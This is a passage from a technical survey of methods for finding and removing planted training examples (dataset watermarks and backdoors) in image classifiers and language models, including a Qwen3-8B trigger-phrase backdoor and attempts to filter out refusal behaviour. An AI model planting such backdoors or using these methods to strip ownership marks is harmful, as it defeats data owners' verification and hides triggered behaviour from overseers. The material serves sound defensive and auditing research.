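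provided that i is at least K. An example with the right label can therefore score at most 1/i. An example with the wrong label loses a little for every correctly labelled example that lies farther away. Suppose the stamped frog is the 20th nearest example to a validation photograph of a frog, and the next 980 are all frogs with the right label. Its score is −(1/20 − 1/1,000), or −0.049. For a validation photograph of a dog its label is right, but it lies far down the list. If it comes 3,000th, it can gain at most 1/3,000, or about 0.0003. One frog photograph thus costs it more than a hundred dog photographs can give back.

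This reasoning assumes that the pattern has little effect on the features. A large pattern, such as a word written across a face, may instead make the stamped images cluster together in feature space. They all carry the same label, so a check that only compared each image with its neighbours in the training set could miss them. Scoring against unmarked validation images avoids this problem, because the cluster is far from all of them and can contribute little to classifying them. But the stamped images' scores will be close to zero rather than clearly negative, so they are harder to distinguish from ordinary images that matter little.

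The choice of features can decide whether the search works at all. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows this with an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and none of the images. The paper's simplest check, a close relative of KNN-Shapley that needs no validation data, scores each image by the share of its nearest neighbours in the training set that have a different label. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. When the attack mostly relabelled dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the altered labels, barely better than guessing. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen the labels. The same type of network as the first, trained on the correct labels, gave 0.995, so the poor result came from learning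 the wrong labels and not from the type of network.

### Reading a detection curve

Researchers who planted the marks can count how many marked examples a ranking places near the bottom. They usually draw a detection curve, with the share of the training data inspected on the horizontal axis and the share of the marks found on the vertical axis. A random order gives a diagonal line, since inspecting 20% of the data finds about 20% of the marks. If 10% of the images are marked, the curve for a perfect ranking rises in a straight line to 100% at the 10% point and stays there.

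How many unmarked images the trainer would lose depends on the number of marked images as well as on the curve. Let p be the marked share of the dataset, x the share of the dataset deleted, and y the share of the marked images found. Then a fraction py/x of the deleted images were marked, and the trainer loses a fraction (x − py)/(1 − p) of the unmarked images.

| Marked share of dataset | Share deleted | Marks found | Deleted images that were marked | Unmarked images lost |
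|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 13% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 3% | 20% | 80% | 12% | 18% |

The last three rows are the same point on the curve. With 10% marks, two in five of the deleted images were marked, compared with only about one in eight with 3% marks.

Single-number summaries such as the AUROC can mislead because they cover the whole ranking, while a trainer deletes only the most suspicious examples. Dey and Islam compared two other ways of finding the dogs relabelled as cats: Confident Learning, which flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability, and a method that compares each image with the average features of each class. Confident Learning had the slightly higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951, yet it retrieved only about half as many of the wrong labels. With the class-average method, a trainer would have to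 delete 2,082 correctly labelled images to find 90% of the wrong labels. That number fell to 69 when the attack mostly relabelled trucks as deer, so wrong labels are evidently harder to find when the two classes look alike.

Drawing a detection curve requires knowing which examples are marked. A real trainer usually doesn't know how many marks there are, so they must decide where to stop without the curve.

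### Pattern-based marks

Wu and colleagues tested both types of watermark on small image datasets. PubFig-83 contains photographs of faces, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Images | Marked | Mark | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 10% | Altered corner pixels | Convolutional network |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 10% | Altered corner pixels | Convolutional network |
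| PubFig-83 | 1,000 | 10% | The word "TEST" | ResNet18 |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 10% | Unrelated images | Logistic regression |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 3% | Unrelated images | Convolutional network |
| SVHN | 3,000 | 3% | Unrelated images | ResNet18 |

The first three rows cover pattern-based watermarks. On Fashion-MNIST, KNN-Shapley and TMC-Shapley found the marks about equally well, but TMC-Shapley took much longer. On MNIST and PubFig-83, TMC-Shapley, G-Shapley and exact leave-one-out produced no scores within three hours because the dataset or the network was too large. KNN-Shapley beat the remaining methods.

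Those wins are weak evidence because, without the three slower methods, KNN-Shapley was compared on MNIST and PubFig-83 only with a random order and the nearest-neighbour version of leave-one-out. That version did about as well as a random order in Wu and colleagues' comparison of feature networks. Fashion-MNIST was the only pattern-based test that compared KNN-Shapley with another estimate of the Shapley value, and the two roughly tied. The experiments do support using KNN-Shapley to save computation, since it gave useful rankings where the others gave none.

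Three hours is also a short limit for a trainer who stands to gain a whole dataset. *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (2021) reports a similar test with a longer limit, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some of the images carried a "Trojan square", a small square that an attacker stamps on images before giving them a chosen label. The purpose is sabotage, but the altered images have the same structure as a pattern-based watermark. After 24 hours, leave-one-out and every Shapley method except KNN-Shapley had still not finished.

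The same work offers another way to reduce the computation, called DataSifter, which may work better than the nearest-neighbour shortcut. DataSifter measured the performance of a small network on 4,000 subsets drawn from 1,000 of the images, which took less than five hours. It then learned to predict the performance of subsets it had not tried, including ones with images from outside the 1,000. Using these predictions to choose among all 10,000 images, it was better at finding the stamped ones than KNN-Shapley and the other methods that had finished.

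The start of the detection curve matters most for a pattern-based mark. Once someone inspects the lowest-scoring photographs and sees "TEST" written across several faces, they know what the mark looks like and no longer need the scores to find the rest.

### Instance-based marks

Averaged scores didn't work for instance-based marks. In the MNIST experiment, Wu and colleagues found that both marked and ordinary images had low scores on some validation images, so the averages did not separate them well. An abstract swirl labelled "automobile" doesn't help a model classify photographs, but it is too different from them to do much harm. An ordinary ship helps the model recognise ships but slightly worsens its predictions on images of other things, so the ship's average score may be no higher than the swirl's.

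Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the average with an example's highest score on any validation image, a measure they call max-KNN-Shapley. A low maximum should indicate a picture unlike any in the validation set, because an ordinary image should be valuable for at least one validation image.

The five-image case from the previous section, with K = 2, shows the difference. Suppose examples 1, 2 and 4 are ships, example 3 is a frog, and example 5 is a swirl labelled "frog". The first validation image is a ship, and the training examples are numbered from nearest to farthest from it, as before. The second validation image is a frog, and its nearest example is 3, followed by 4, 1, 2 and the swirl.

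| | 1 (ship) | 2 (ship) | 3 (frog) | 4 (ship) | 5 (swirl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the ship | 0.417 | 0.417 | −0.083 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score on the frog | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The swirl has the same average score as example 4, a good photograph of a ship. If we added another frog to the validation set and kept the training examples in the same order, the ship's average would fall to 0.05 and the swirl's would rise to 0.133, so the trainer would delete the ship first. The maximum scores would not change, and the swirl's would still be the lowest.

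The swirl can't score above 0.2 because the farthest of N examples scores 1/N if its label matches and 0 if it doesn't. An example that is always farthest is therefore limited to 1/N, however many validation images there are. In a dataset of 10,000 images, that limit is 0.0001. If the 1,000 images of one class are the nearest 1,000 to a validation image of that class, each scores 0.001, ten times that limit.

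The highest possible score for a marked image rises only slightly when there are many of them, even though they can't all be the farthest. If 1,000 abstract pictures occupy the last 1,000 of 10,000 places, the nearest of them is in place 9,001 and can score at most 1/9,001, or 0.00011. The maximum can therefore still separate marked images from the rest when they make up a tenth of the dataset, as they did in the MNIST experiment. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, max-KNN-Shapley found the marked images sooner than every other method Wu and colleagues tried.

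Like the average, the maximum is low for legitimate images that have no close counterpart in the validation set. Unlike the average, it can also miss a marked image that is close to only one validation image with the same label. The maximum also lacks the additivity that makes averaged Shapley values interpretable, although this hardly matters for a ranking.

A more serious problem is that Wu and colleagues switched to the maximum after seeing that averages failed, and they could see this because they knew which images were marked. A trainer who suspects a watermark but doesn't know its type would have to inspect the bottom of both rankings. That adds little computation, since both rankings use the same individual scores, but the trainer would have to look through more images.

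Wu and colleagues write that it is "always possible for the model trainer to remove the watermarks". Their experiments don't test this. They measured what share of the marks was found as more of the data was inspected, and they give the results only as curves. They did check beforehand that the instance-based marks worked, and the marked models gave the planted answer for 98% to 100% of the marked images. But they report neither accuracy nor watermark success rate after deleting the low-scoring examples and retraining, so we don't know how much of the watermark a trainer would remove or how much accuracy the model would lose. Six small experiments on two old kinds of mark are also weak evidence for "always".

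### Comparing datasets instead of models

*LAVA* uses a different kind of importance score, which doesn't estimate any model's performance. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, measure how far the training set is from the validation set and ask which examples increase the distance. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection into another by moving its members. The cost of moving a training example to a validation example is

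cost = distance between their features + c · distance between their classes

where c is a weight. The distance between two classes is itself a transport distance, between the training images with the first label and the validation images with the second. An example's score depends on how the total cost would change if that example counted for slightly more and the others for slightly less. If the total would rise, the example gets a low value. The program that solves the transport problem produces these rates of change as a by-product, so scoring the examples takes almost no further work.

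A stamped frog labelled "dog" is far from every validation image, because the validation dogs have the same label but look different, and the validation frogs look similar but belong to another class. According to Just and colleagues, the method works on such images because it uses both distances.

Their main test put a Trojan square on 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 5%, and labelled them "airplane". The validation set contained 10,000 clean images, which they also used to train the network that supplied the features. The 20% of training images with the lowest values included at least 80% of the marked ones. A trainer who deleted these 10,000 images would remove at least 2,000 marked images, four times as many as expected from random deletion, but also up to 8,000 unmarked images, about one in six of the good ones.

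(Just and colleagues define their detection rate as the percentage of removed images that are bad. With 2,500 marks and 10,000 removals, that figure couldn't exceed 25%. The 80% is the share of the marks found.)

The method did better with a larger pattern. Just and colleagues blended a picture of Hello Kitty into 1,764 of about 36,000 traffic-sign photographs and relabelled them. All 1,764 were among the 5,000 lowest-valued images. With KNN-Shapley, the next best method, they were all included only in the lowest-valued 11,000 or so. In the CIFAR-10 test, Just and colleagues also retrained models after deleting images, and the planted response began to weaken much earlier with *LAVA* than with most of the other scores.

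### Disagreements between the tests

Later comparisons are less consistent. In the CIFAR-10 test by Just and colleagues, *LAVA* and TracIn-Clean beat KNN-Shapley and influence functions by a wide margin. TracIn-Clean scores an example by adding up how much the validation loss changes each time the model learns from it. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) repeated the test with the Trojan square on 10% of the images. KNN-Shapley continued to work as the dataset grew to the full 50,000 images, while influence functions and a version of TracIn did poorly at finding the marks.

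Differences in set-up may account for some of this. The second test used a version of TracIn that compared the loss only at the beginning and end of training. Kessler and colleagues also adjusted K for KNN-Shapley after finding that its performance was sensitive to the choice. They counted the marked images found in the first quarter of the ranking. Because 10% of the images were marked, a perfect method would place them all in the first tenth, so this measure can give the same result for an excellent ranking and a mediocre one.

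*LAVA* ran out of memory on the largest dataset. It compares every training image with every validation image in one calculation, and for two sets of 100,000 images, the table of these comparisons alone takes at least 74 gigabytes. Kessler and colleagues avoid this by splitting both sets into batches, solving a small transport problem for each pair of batches, and combining the answers. Their version handled all 50,000 images on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

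The amount of clean validation data seems to matter more than the choice between these methods. Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, tested a small stamped patch on 3% of a set of CIFAR-10 images, and *LAVA* did much worse than their own score. Their score for an example is

(1 − λ) · (average similarity to validation images − average similarity to other training images) − λ · (disagreement between its label and a classifier's prediction)

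where λ sets the balance between the two parts, and the classifier has learned only from the validation set. A stamped frog labelled "dog" should lose on the second part even if the patch barely changes its features. KNN-Shapley also found the patched images less well than this score did.

Zhu and colleagues used only 300 validation images in most of their experiments, compared with 10,000 in the original *LAVA* test. When Just and colleagues used their method to look for randomly changed labels, cutting the validation set from 10,000 images to 5,000 made little difference, but with 2,000 or fewer the detection rate fell by more than half. The smaller validation set is therefore a likely reason for the poor result, though the two tests also used different patterns and different proportions of marked images.

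The 80% figure therefore applies to a well-equipped trainer, one who has ten thousand clean, correctly labelled images, or a fifth as many as the whole training set. A trainer with that many images has less need for the owner's data. With only a few hundred, a trainer may find fewer of the marks.

### Newer marks

All of these tests use old and fairly obvious marks: patches, blended pictures and unrelated images with assigned labels. No known test from 2025 or 2026 applies importance scores to newer ownership marks such as domain watermarks, though one may exist. The evidence for finding ownership marks still comes mainly from Wu and colleagues' six experiments. The patch results from *LAVA*, *SAVA* and *KAIROS* are useful because the altered images are built in the same way as watermarked ones, but none of the three was designed to test an owner's watermark.

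Recent work on finding planted examples often leaves out importance scores. *SCR* (2026) compares a new detector with eight others on a range of backdoor attacks, and none of the eight uses Shapley values, influence functions or transport-based scores. Its standard is also stricter than a detection curve, because it reports both the share of planted examples found and the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, and counts a detector as failed if it finds fewer than 80% of the planted examples. By default, detectors that need clean data get 30 images per class, which for CIFAR-10 would be 300 images, the number *LAVA* struggled with.

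Some of the detectors in that comparison look for unusual structure inside a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam tested one of them, SPECTRE, on the trucks relabelled as deer. To find 90% of the wrong labels, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the class-average method on outside features had to delete 69. This result favours methods that compare an image with its label, as KNN-Shapley does, but the attack suited those methods because only the labels were wrong.

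Detectors that ignore labels can need features from the trained model rather than from an outside network. Activation clustering, for example, looks for a separate group of images within one class. Among the images labelled "cat", it had an AUROC of 0.903 with features from the model trained on the altered labels and 0.122 with DINOv2 features. The trained model had learned to respond to the planted pattern, so its features set the relabelled images apart. DINOv2 was not trained on the altered labels and had not learned this response. A trainer who relies on one set of features and one score can therefore miss marks that another combination would reveal.

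## Tracing a suspicious output back to the examples that caused it

Marked examples have little effect on a model's ordinary performance, so a ranking against unmarked validation data puts them near the bottom. But they strongly affect the planted response, so an auditor who has a suspicious output can score every training example by how much it contributed to that output and check the top of the ranking.

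The numbers in this table are invented to show the difference. The hypothetical dataset has 10,000 photographs, including 100 frog photographs stamped with a cross and labelled "dog". Each row shows the result of deleting some images and retraining the model.

| Images deleted | Accuracy on plain photographs | Probability of "dog" for a ship with the cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.98 |
| 100 ordinary frogs | 89.7% | 0.98 |
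| 100 blurred photographs | 90.0% | 0.97 |
| 100 stamped frogs | 90.1% | 0.03 |

On plain photographs, the model does about as well without the stamped frogs as without the blurred photographs, so a ranking by usefulness would hardly separate the two groups. For the ship with the cross, only the stamped frogs matter. Deleting just one stamped frog would change neither column, so a good score has to credit each one for the group's combined effect.

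### Why influence estimates overlook planted examples

Influence functions and related methods avoid retraining by comparing the gradient for a training example with the gradient for the suspicious output. If a training step on the example also makes the output more likely, the two gradients point in similar directions and their product is positive. But the size of the product also depends on the gradients' lengths, and *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that this can hide planted examples.

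An example's gradient is the product of two factors: how much the loss changes with the model's output, and how much the output changes with the parameters. For the usual classification loss, the first factor is p − 1 for the labelled class, where p is the probability the model gives that class. Its size is 0.4 when p is 0.6, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. An example that the model has learned almost perfectly therefore has a tiny gradient and a tiny influence score. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that for common loss functions, a smaller loss always means a smaller first factor when the model has a single output, though there are exceptions with several classes.

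This penalty affects planted examples because they all teach the model the same simple link. The model soon predicts each of them with great confidence, so each one gets a low importance estimate.

Renormalisation corrects this by dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Suppose the gradient for the suspicious output is (1, 0), that of a well-learned marked example is (0.01, 0), and that of a difficult ordinary photograph is (0.4, 3). The dot products with the output's gradient are 0.01 for the marked example and 0.4 for the photograph. After renormalisation they are 1 and 0.13, so the marked example ranks first.

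Hammoudeh and Lowd's main score applies this to a version of TracIn that adds up gradient products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Apart from a constant factor, the renormalised score for a training example z and a test input q is

GAS(z, q) = Σ over checkpoints t of ηₜ · cos(gradient for z, gradient for q)

where η is the learning rate and cos the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. The gradient for q uses the label that the model actually gave, since the auditor wants to explain that answer even if it is wrong. Using several checkpoints also helps, because some date from before the model had learned the planted link.

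To test the idea, they trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, with or without 150 added handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained with the zeros called every new zero an aeroplane, while those trained without them misclassified new zeros 47.5% of the time, close to chance, so the added images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four existing estimators they tried consistently put the zeros among the five most influential images, and influence functions put frogs at the top. Renormalisation improved every estimator, raising the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by a factor of up to 25. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the planted share of the data for a random one.

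Some layers of a network still have much larger gradients than others. In another experiment, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the gradient. A variant of GAS therefore renormalises each layer separately.

### Deleting until the answer changes

Given one suspicious output, Hammoudeh and Lowd delete the training examples with unusually high GAS scores, retrain, and repeat until the model no longer gives the planted answer. This stopping rule determines how much to delete, which is hard to decide when ranking examples against validation data. The method also needs no clean validation set.

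The method was tested on four published attacks, including an image backdoor with 150 altered photographs in a training set of 10,000 and a text attack with 50 altered sentences among about 67,000. Another attack used 50 subtly altered photographs, all correctly labelled, in a set of 25,000.

| Planted examples | Planted examples deleted | Ordinary examples deleted | Attack success before |
|---|---|---|---|
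| Speech with a burst of noise | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Photographs with a pattern | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Altered sentences | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Altered photographs, correct labels | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The success rate for the chosen output always fell to zero because the procedure stops only when that output changes. The effect on other inputs is better evidence. Working from a single output, the procedure cut the overall success rate from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the patterned photographs. An owner testing 100 images under the conditions described earlier needs a watermark success rate of roughly one third, so an ownership mark weakened this much would fail verification.

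The last row is relevant to clean-label marks, which methods that look for wrong labels tend to miss. A defence designed for that attack deletes images whose nearest neighbours have a different label. Its developers report that it discarded 4.3% of ordinary images on average, compared with at most 0.03% here.

All four attacks planted few examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that their method may fail when planted examples make up as much as 10% of the data, because they are too common to stand out. The CIFAR-10 watermark described at the start used that proportion. If an owner stamps 5,000 of the 50,000 images and gives them all one label, about half of the images with that label are marked. The marked images might still rank highest for a suspicious output, but a cut-off based on what is unusual within the class could no longer separate them from the rest.

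### Comparing influence before and after changing the input

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, look at how an example's influence changes when the auditor alters the suspicious input. They start with one affected test image and estimate every training example's influence on it. They then blur, rotate or recolour the image, pair it with a random label, and estimate the influence again:

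change = influence on the altered input − influence on the original input

Altering the input and its label breaks the link between the pattern and the planted answer, so the influence of the planted examples should drop sharply. Ordinary examples don't rely on that link, so their influence should change less or in no consistent direction. The influence of some ordinary examples does drop sharply after one alteration, but few show this drop every time. The method therefore repeats the comparison with many alterations and flags an example only if its influence drops by more than a set threshold in nearly all of them.

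Most of the method's ability to find planted images comes from changing the label, and changing the image as well reduces false alarms. In one CIFAR-10 test, changing only the label found all the planted images, while changing only the image found about a quarter of them. With the label change alone, just 6.3% of the flagged images were planted. Making both changes raised that share to 13.3% and still found all the planted images.

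The main experiments used 500 planted images in CIFAR-10, or 1%, and fewer in CIFAR-100. The next table compares the method with EK-FAC, the practical approximation to influence functions that it builds on. In each cell, the first figure is the share of planted images found and the second is the share of flagged images that were planted.

| Dataset and planted images | Δ-Influence | EK-FAC alone |
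|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern over the whole image | 100% / 13.3% | 100% / 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patch in the corner | 99.1% / 17.6% | 67.1% / 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images with correct labels | 19.4% / 3.3% | 17.4% / 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern over the whole image | 100% / 2.9% | 96.8% / 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, patch in the corner | 96.9% / 37.3% | 70.0% / 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100, altered images with correct labels | 62.4% / 2.1% | 47.2% / 0.4% |

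Most of the flagged images were not poisoned. In the first row, Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisoned ones, while EK-FAC alone flagged about 17,000, a third of the dataset. Retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for EK-FAC.

When tested on CIFAR-10 against Witches' Brew, the attack with correct labels, the method found fewer than a fifth of the planted images, yet deleting everything it flagged reduced the attack's success from 100% to zero. When the researchers instead deleted the planted images it had missed, success stayed at 100%. They conclude that only a few of the planted images had any effect. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first deletion also removed nearly 3,000 ordinary images that the scores had tied to the same output, and removing those may have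 helped stop the attack. The attack also targets a single test image, so each run either succeeds or fails, and the results average only three runs.

Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so Li, Li and colleagues also tried methods for removing the flagged images' influence from an existing model. One that avoids retraining from scratch worked about as well as full retraining. Two others removed the planted behaviour but greatly reduced accuracy, because they also removed the influence of the many images that had been flagged wrongly.

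The method also works with a larger share of planted examples. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the researchers planted a patch in 10% of the training images. From a single affected output, the method found all the patched images, and about half of the flagged images were patched. Deleting them cut the attack's success to 0.8%. With five affected outputs instead of one, two thirds of the flagged images were patched.

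### Tests from 2026

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ask how much less certain the model's output would be if a group of examples had been missing from its training. For a group S and a test input q, their score is

InfoLoss(S, q) = H(output for q, trained without S) − H(output for q, trained on everything)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Retraining for every group would be impossible, so they replace the trained network with a simpler statistical model, built from its gradients, whose uncertainty they can calculate directly. For a single example, the score resembles an influence estimate divided by the sizes of the quantities involved, much like renormalised influence. For a group, it also takes account of overlap between examples.

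The InfoLoss score was tested on CIFAR-10 with ten planted patterns, one for each class, each stamped on 50 training images. Each method was given a new image with one of the patterns and had to find the 50 training images that carried it, using only the final model. InfoLoss ranked those 50 images highest. The EK-FAC version of influence functions found 5.8% of them, and raw gradient products found 1.0%, about the same as guessing.

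A very simple method, which compared the new image with each training image using features from the marked model's next-to-last layer, found 98.5%. As with activation clustering, these features set the patterned images apart, so an auditor with a patterned test image may not need a more elaborate method. The experiment covered only small, conspicuous patterns, and Tailor and colleagues did not test whether deleting the retrieved images would remove the planted response.

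Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, did retrain a language model after deleting training records. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the phrase in a different context and the right answer, so the phrase alone did not identify the harmful records. The trained model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of new questions with the phrase in the harmful context, and remained about 94% accurate on ordinary questions.

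The ranking depended heavily on which aspect of the output the researchers tried to explain. TracIn's AUPRC was 0.481 when they measured the loss over the whole response, and 0.872 when they measured only the model's raw score for the planted answer. A random ranking scored 0.105. The response includes an explanation as well as the answer, so averaging the loss over all of it dilutes the part that the harmful records changed. The raw score may also help because, unlike the loss, it doesn't flatten out once the model is confident.

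They then deleted the 500 highest-ranked records and retrained. The list based on the raw score contained 84.3% of the harmful records, and deleting it reduced the planted behaviour from 80.9% to 5.3%. Deleting exactly the 500 harmful records reduced it to 5.0%. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed in either case. Three other gradient-based methods found no more than about a quarter of the harmful records, and deleting the records they ranked highest left the planted behaviour at around 80% in nearly every version of the test. TracIn was less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUPRC of 0.464, though that model had also learned the planted behaviour less well.

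### Whether influence predicts the effect of deletion

Other studies of language models have found that deleting the examples with the highest influence scores does little. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to find the training examples that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour, then retrained the models with 2.5% of the data either deleted or given double weight. The effects were unstable and no more reliable than those of changing random examples, and they were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted.

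The researchers saw much the same with refusals of harmful requests. On one safety test where higher is better, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that the importance scores rated as supporting refusal gave 0.825, and deleting random examples gave 0.806. When the researchers rewrote the responses in the selected examples to encourage compliance, the safety score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. The importance scores had identified examples with some influence on refusals, but had not predicted the effect of deleting them.

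One reason is that an influence function estimates the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, whereas deletion removes the example altogether. Li, Zhao and colleagues calculated both effects instead of estimating them. In a simple regression model, ranking examples by the effect of a tiny weight increase gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of deletion, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.77 for the largest weight increase they tried. In a small image network, the correlation was close to zero.

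A behaviour may also not come from any small set of examples. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, from a version of the language model OLMo 3. They ranked about 25,000 training documents with several methods, including EK-FAC and a second language model that read each document. Deleting the top 10% was mostly no better than deleting documents at random, and refusing harmful requests was the only habit they could clearly filter out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired most of them before this stage of training, which only brought them out.

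A watermark should be easier to remove than such habits. A model has no reason to link an arbitrary phrase with a particular wrong answer unless the marked records teach it to, and the 5.0% result shows that deleting those records can be enough. The remaining problem is finding them, and here influence functions can do badly even when the responsible examples are known to exist. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 records of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then deleted half the data:

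| How they chose the 6,000 records to delete | Bad records deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each record | 97.3% | 0% |

The language model did best because the bad advice was visible in the text. It would have less evidence to use if a mark were designed to escape notice.

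The evidence on influence functions is mixed. Tailor and colleagues also deleted training examples for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to see which deletions would make it answer test questions wrongly. When they deleted only a few examples, removing those selected using EK-FAC did the most damage. An auditor therefore can't take a high influence score as proof that an example caused an output. The surest check is to delete the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with a random deletion of the same size.

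### What the auditor must have

The auditor needs the training data, including the labels or responses used in training, and access to the model's internals. The final model is enough for Δ-Influence, InfoLoss and feature comparison, but GAS and TracIn work best with checkpoints, which exist only if the trainer saved them. An outside auditor can therefore rarely trace outputs this way without the trainer's cooperation.

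The auditor also needs at least one output that shows the whole planted behaviour. Knowing one of the planted training examples is a poor substitute. When Li, Li and colleagues started from a planted image in the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, deleting the examples they found left the attack fully effective, although the same approach worked on CIFAR-100. Outputs that showed only part of the behaviour also gave worse results. In the language-model test, TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when the question lacked the trigger phrase, and to 0.061 when the question included the phrase but the researchers traced the correct answer instead.

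To find such an output among many candidates, Hammoudeh and Lowd look for test inputs on which an unusual number of training examples have extremely high GAS scores. This identified the affected inputs almost perfectly for three of their four attacks, but it can work only if the candidates include one.

The data owner verifies a pattern-based watermark by sending the model inputs that carry the pattern. A trainer who offers the model as a service may receive these inputs, and one of them could lead the trainer to the marked examples. With an instance-based watermark, the trainer can find each test image by searching the training data for a matching picture, but this doesn't reveal the marked images that the owner has not yet used in a test.

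## Checking whether a watermark is gone after deletion or other treatment

Deleting suspicious examples may not remove the watermark, because the model can still learn the planted response from marked examples that remain. A detection curve shows how many marked examples the trainer found, but not how the finished model behaves, which is what the owner tests. To check whether the watermark is gone, an investigator retrains the model from scratch on the remaining data, measures its accuracy on ordinary images, and runs the owner's verification test on both this model and one trained without any marked examples.

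Even an unmarked model sometimes gives the planted label. When Shao and colleagues showed an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier images with the owner's pattern, it gave that label 10.01% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. A 10% success rate after treatment is therefore no evidence that any of the mark is left.

The trainer can retrain the model to check whether the watermark is gone, but doesn't know what pattern to test for unless the search has turned up some of the marked images. The owner knows the pattern but not which images the trainer deleted, which the check also requires. Before publishing a dataset, an owner can still rehearse the check by applying a removal method, retraining, and testing whether the mark survived. The published results come from researchers who acted as both trainer and owner.

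### Where to draw the line

Studies disagree about how low the success rate must fall before a mark counts as gone. In *REFIT*, a study of removing marks from finished models, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021) trained ten models without marks and chose a limit that none of them exceeded. This gave limits of 20% for CIFAR-10, 10% for CIFAR-100 and 3% for a 500-class version of ImageNet. For one type of mark, made from images that already confuse classifiers, they allowed 58%, since unmarked models gave the owner's answer about half the time.

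Shao and colleagues use a threshold of 25%, together with a p-value of 0.05. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a success rate above 30% as a successful verification. The test that Li, Zhu and colleagues designed requires a success rate of roughly a third with 100 test images. By their formula, 1,000 images would lower this to about 27%, but it can't fall below 25% however many images are used, because the test allows 5% for chance and adds a margin of 20 points.

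A CIFAR-10 model with a success rate of 18% would count as clean under all of these limits, although it gives the planted answer almost twice as often as an unmarked model. On 1,000 test images, it would give about 180 planted answers instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than 20. But the excess might come from the treatment rather than the mark, if the treatment made the model more likely to output that label. To check this, the investigator would have to put an unmarked model through the same treatment.

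One run may not be enough to tell whether a watermark is gone. In tests by Zhu, Liang and colleagues, a clean-label mark called Narcissus had an average success rate of 43.75% after a treatment that prunes little-used parts of a network and then trains it further. The standard deviation over three runs was 14.41 points, so a single run could easily have fallen on either side of 30%.

### How many marks are enough

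The main test by Just and colleagues, with 2,500 marks among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, gives an idea of how many marks a good search can leave behind. Suppose a trainer deletes the 10,000 lowest-scoring images and removes exactly 2,000 marked images along with 8,000 unmarked ones. Then 500 marked images remain among 40,000, and the marked share falls from 5% to 1.25%. In general, if the trainer deletes a fraction x of the dataset and this removes a fraction y of the marks, the marked share changes from p to

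p′ = p · (1 − y) / (1 − x)

Here that is 0.05 · 0.2 / 0.8. Each unmarked image deleted by mistake shrinks the denominator, so the surviving marks make up a slightly larger share of the training data.

For a simple visible pattern, 1.25% is probably plenty. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) measured success rates on CIFAR-10 with very few marked images, using BadNets, a well-known attack that stamps a small patch on each image:

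| Marked images out of 50,000 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Success rate | 91.8% | 93.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |

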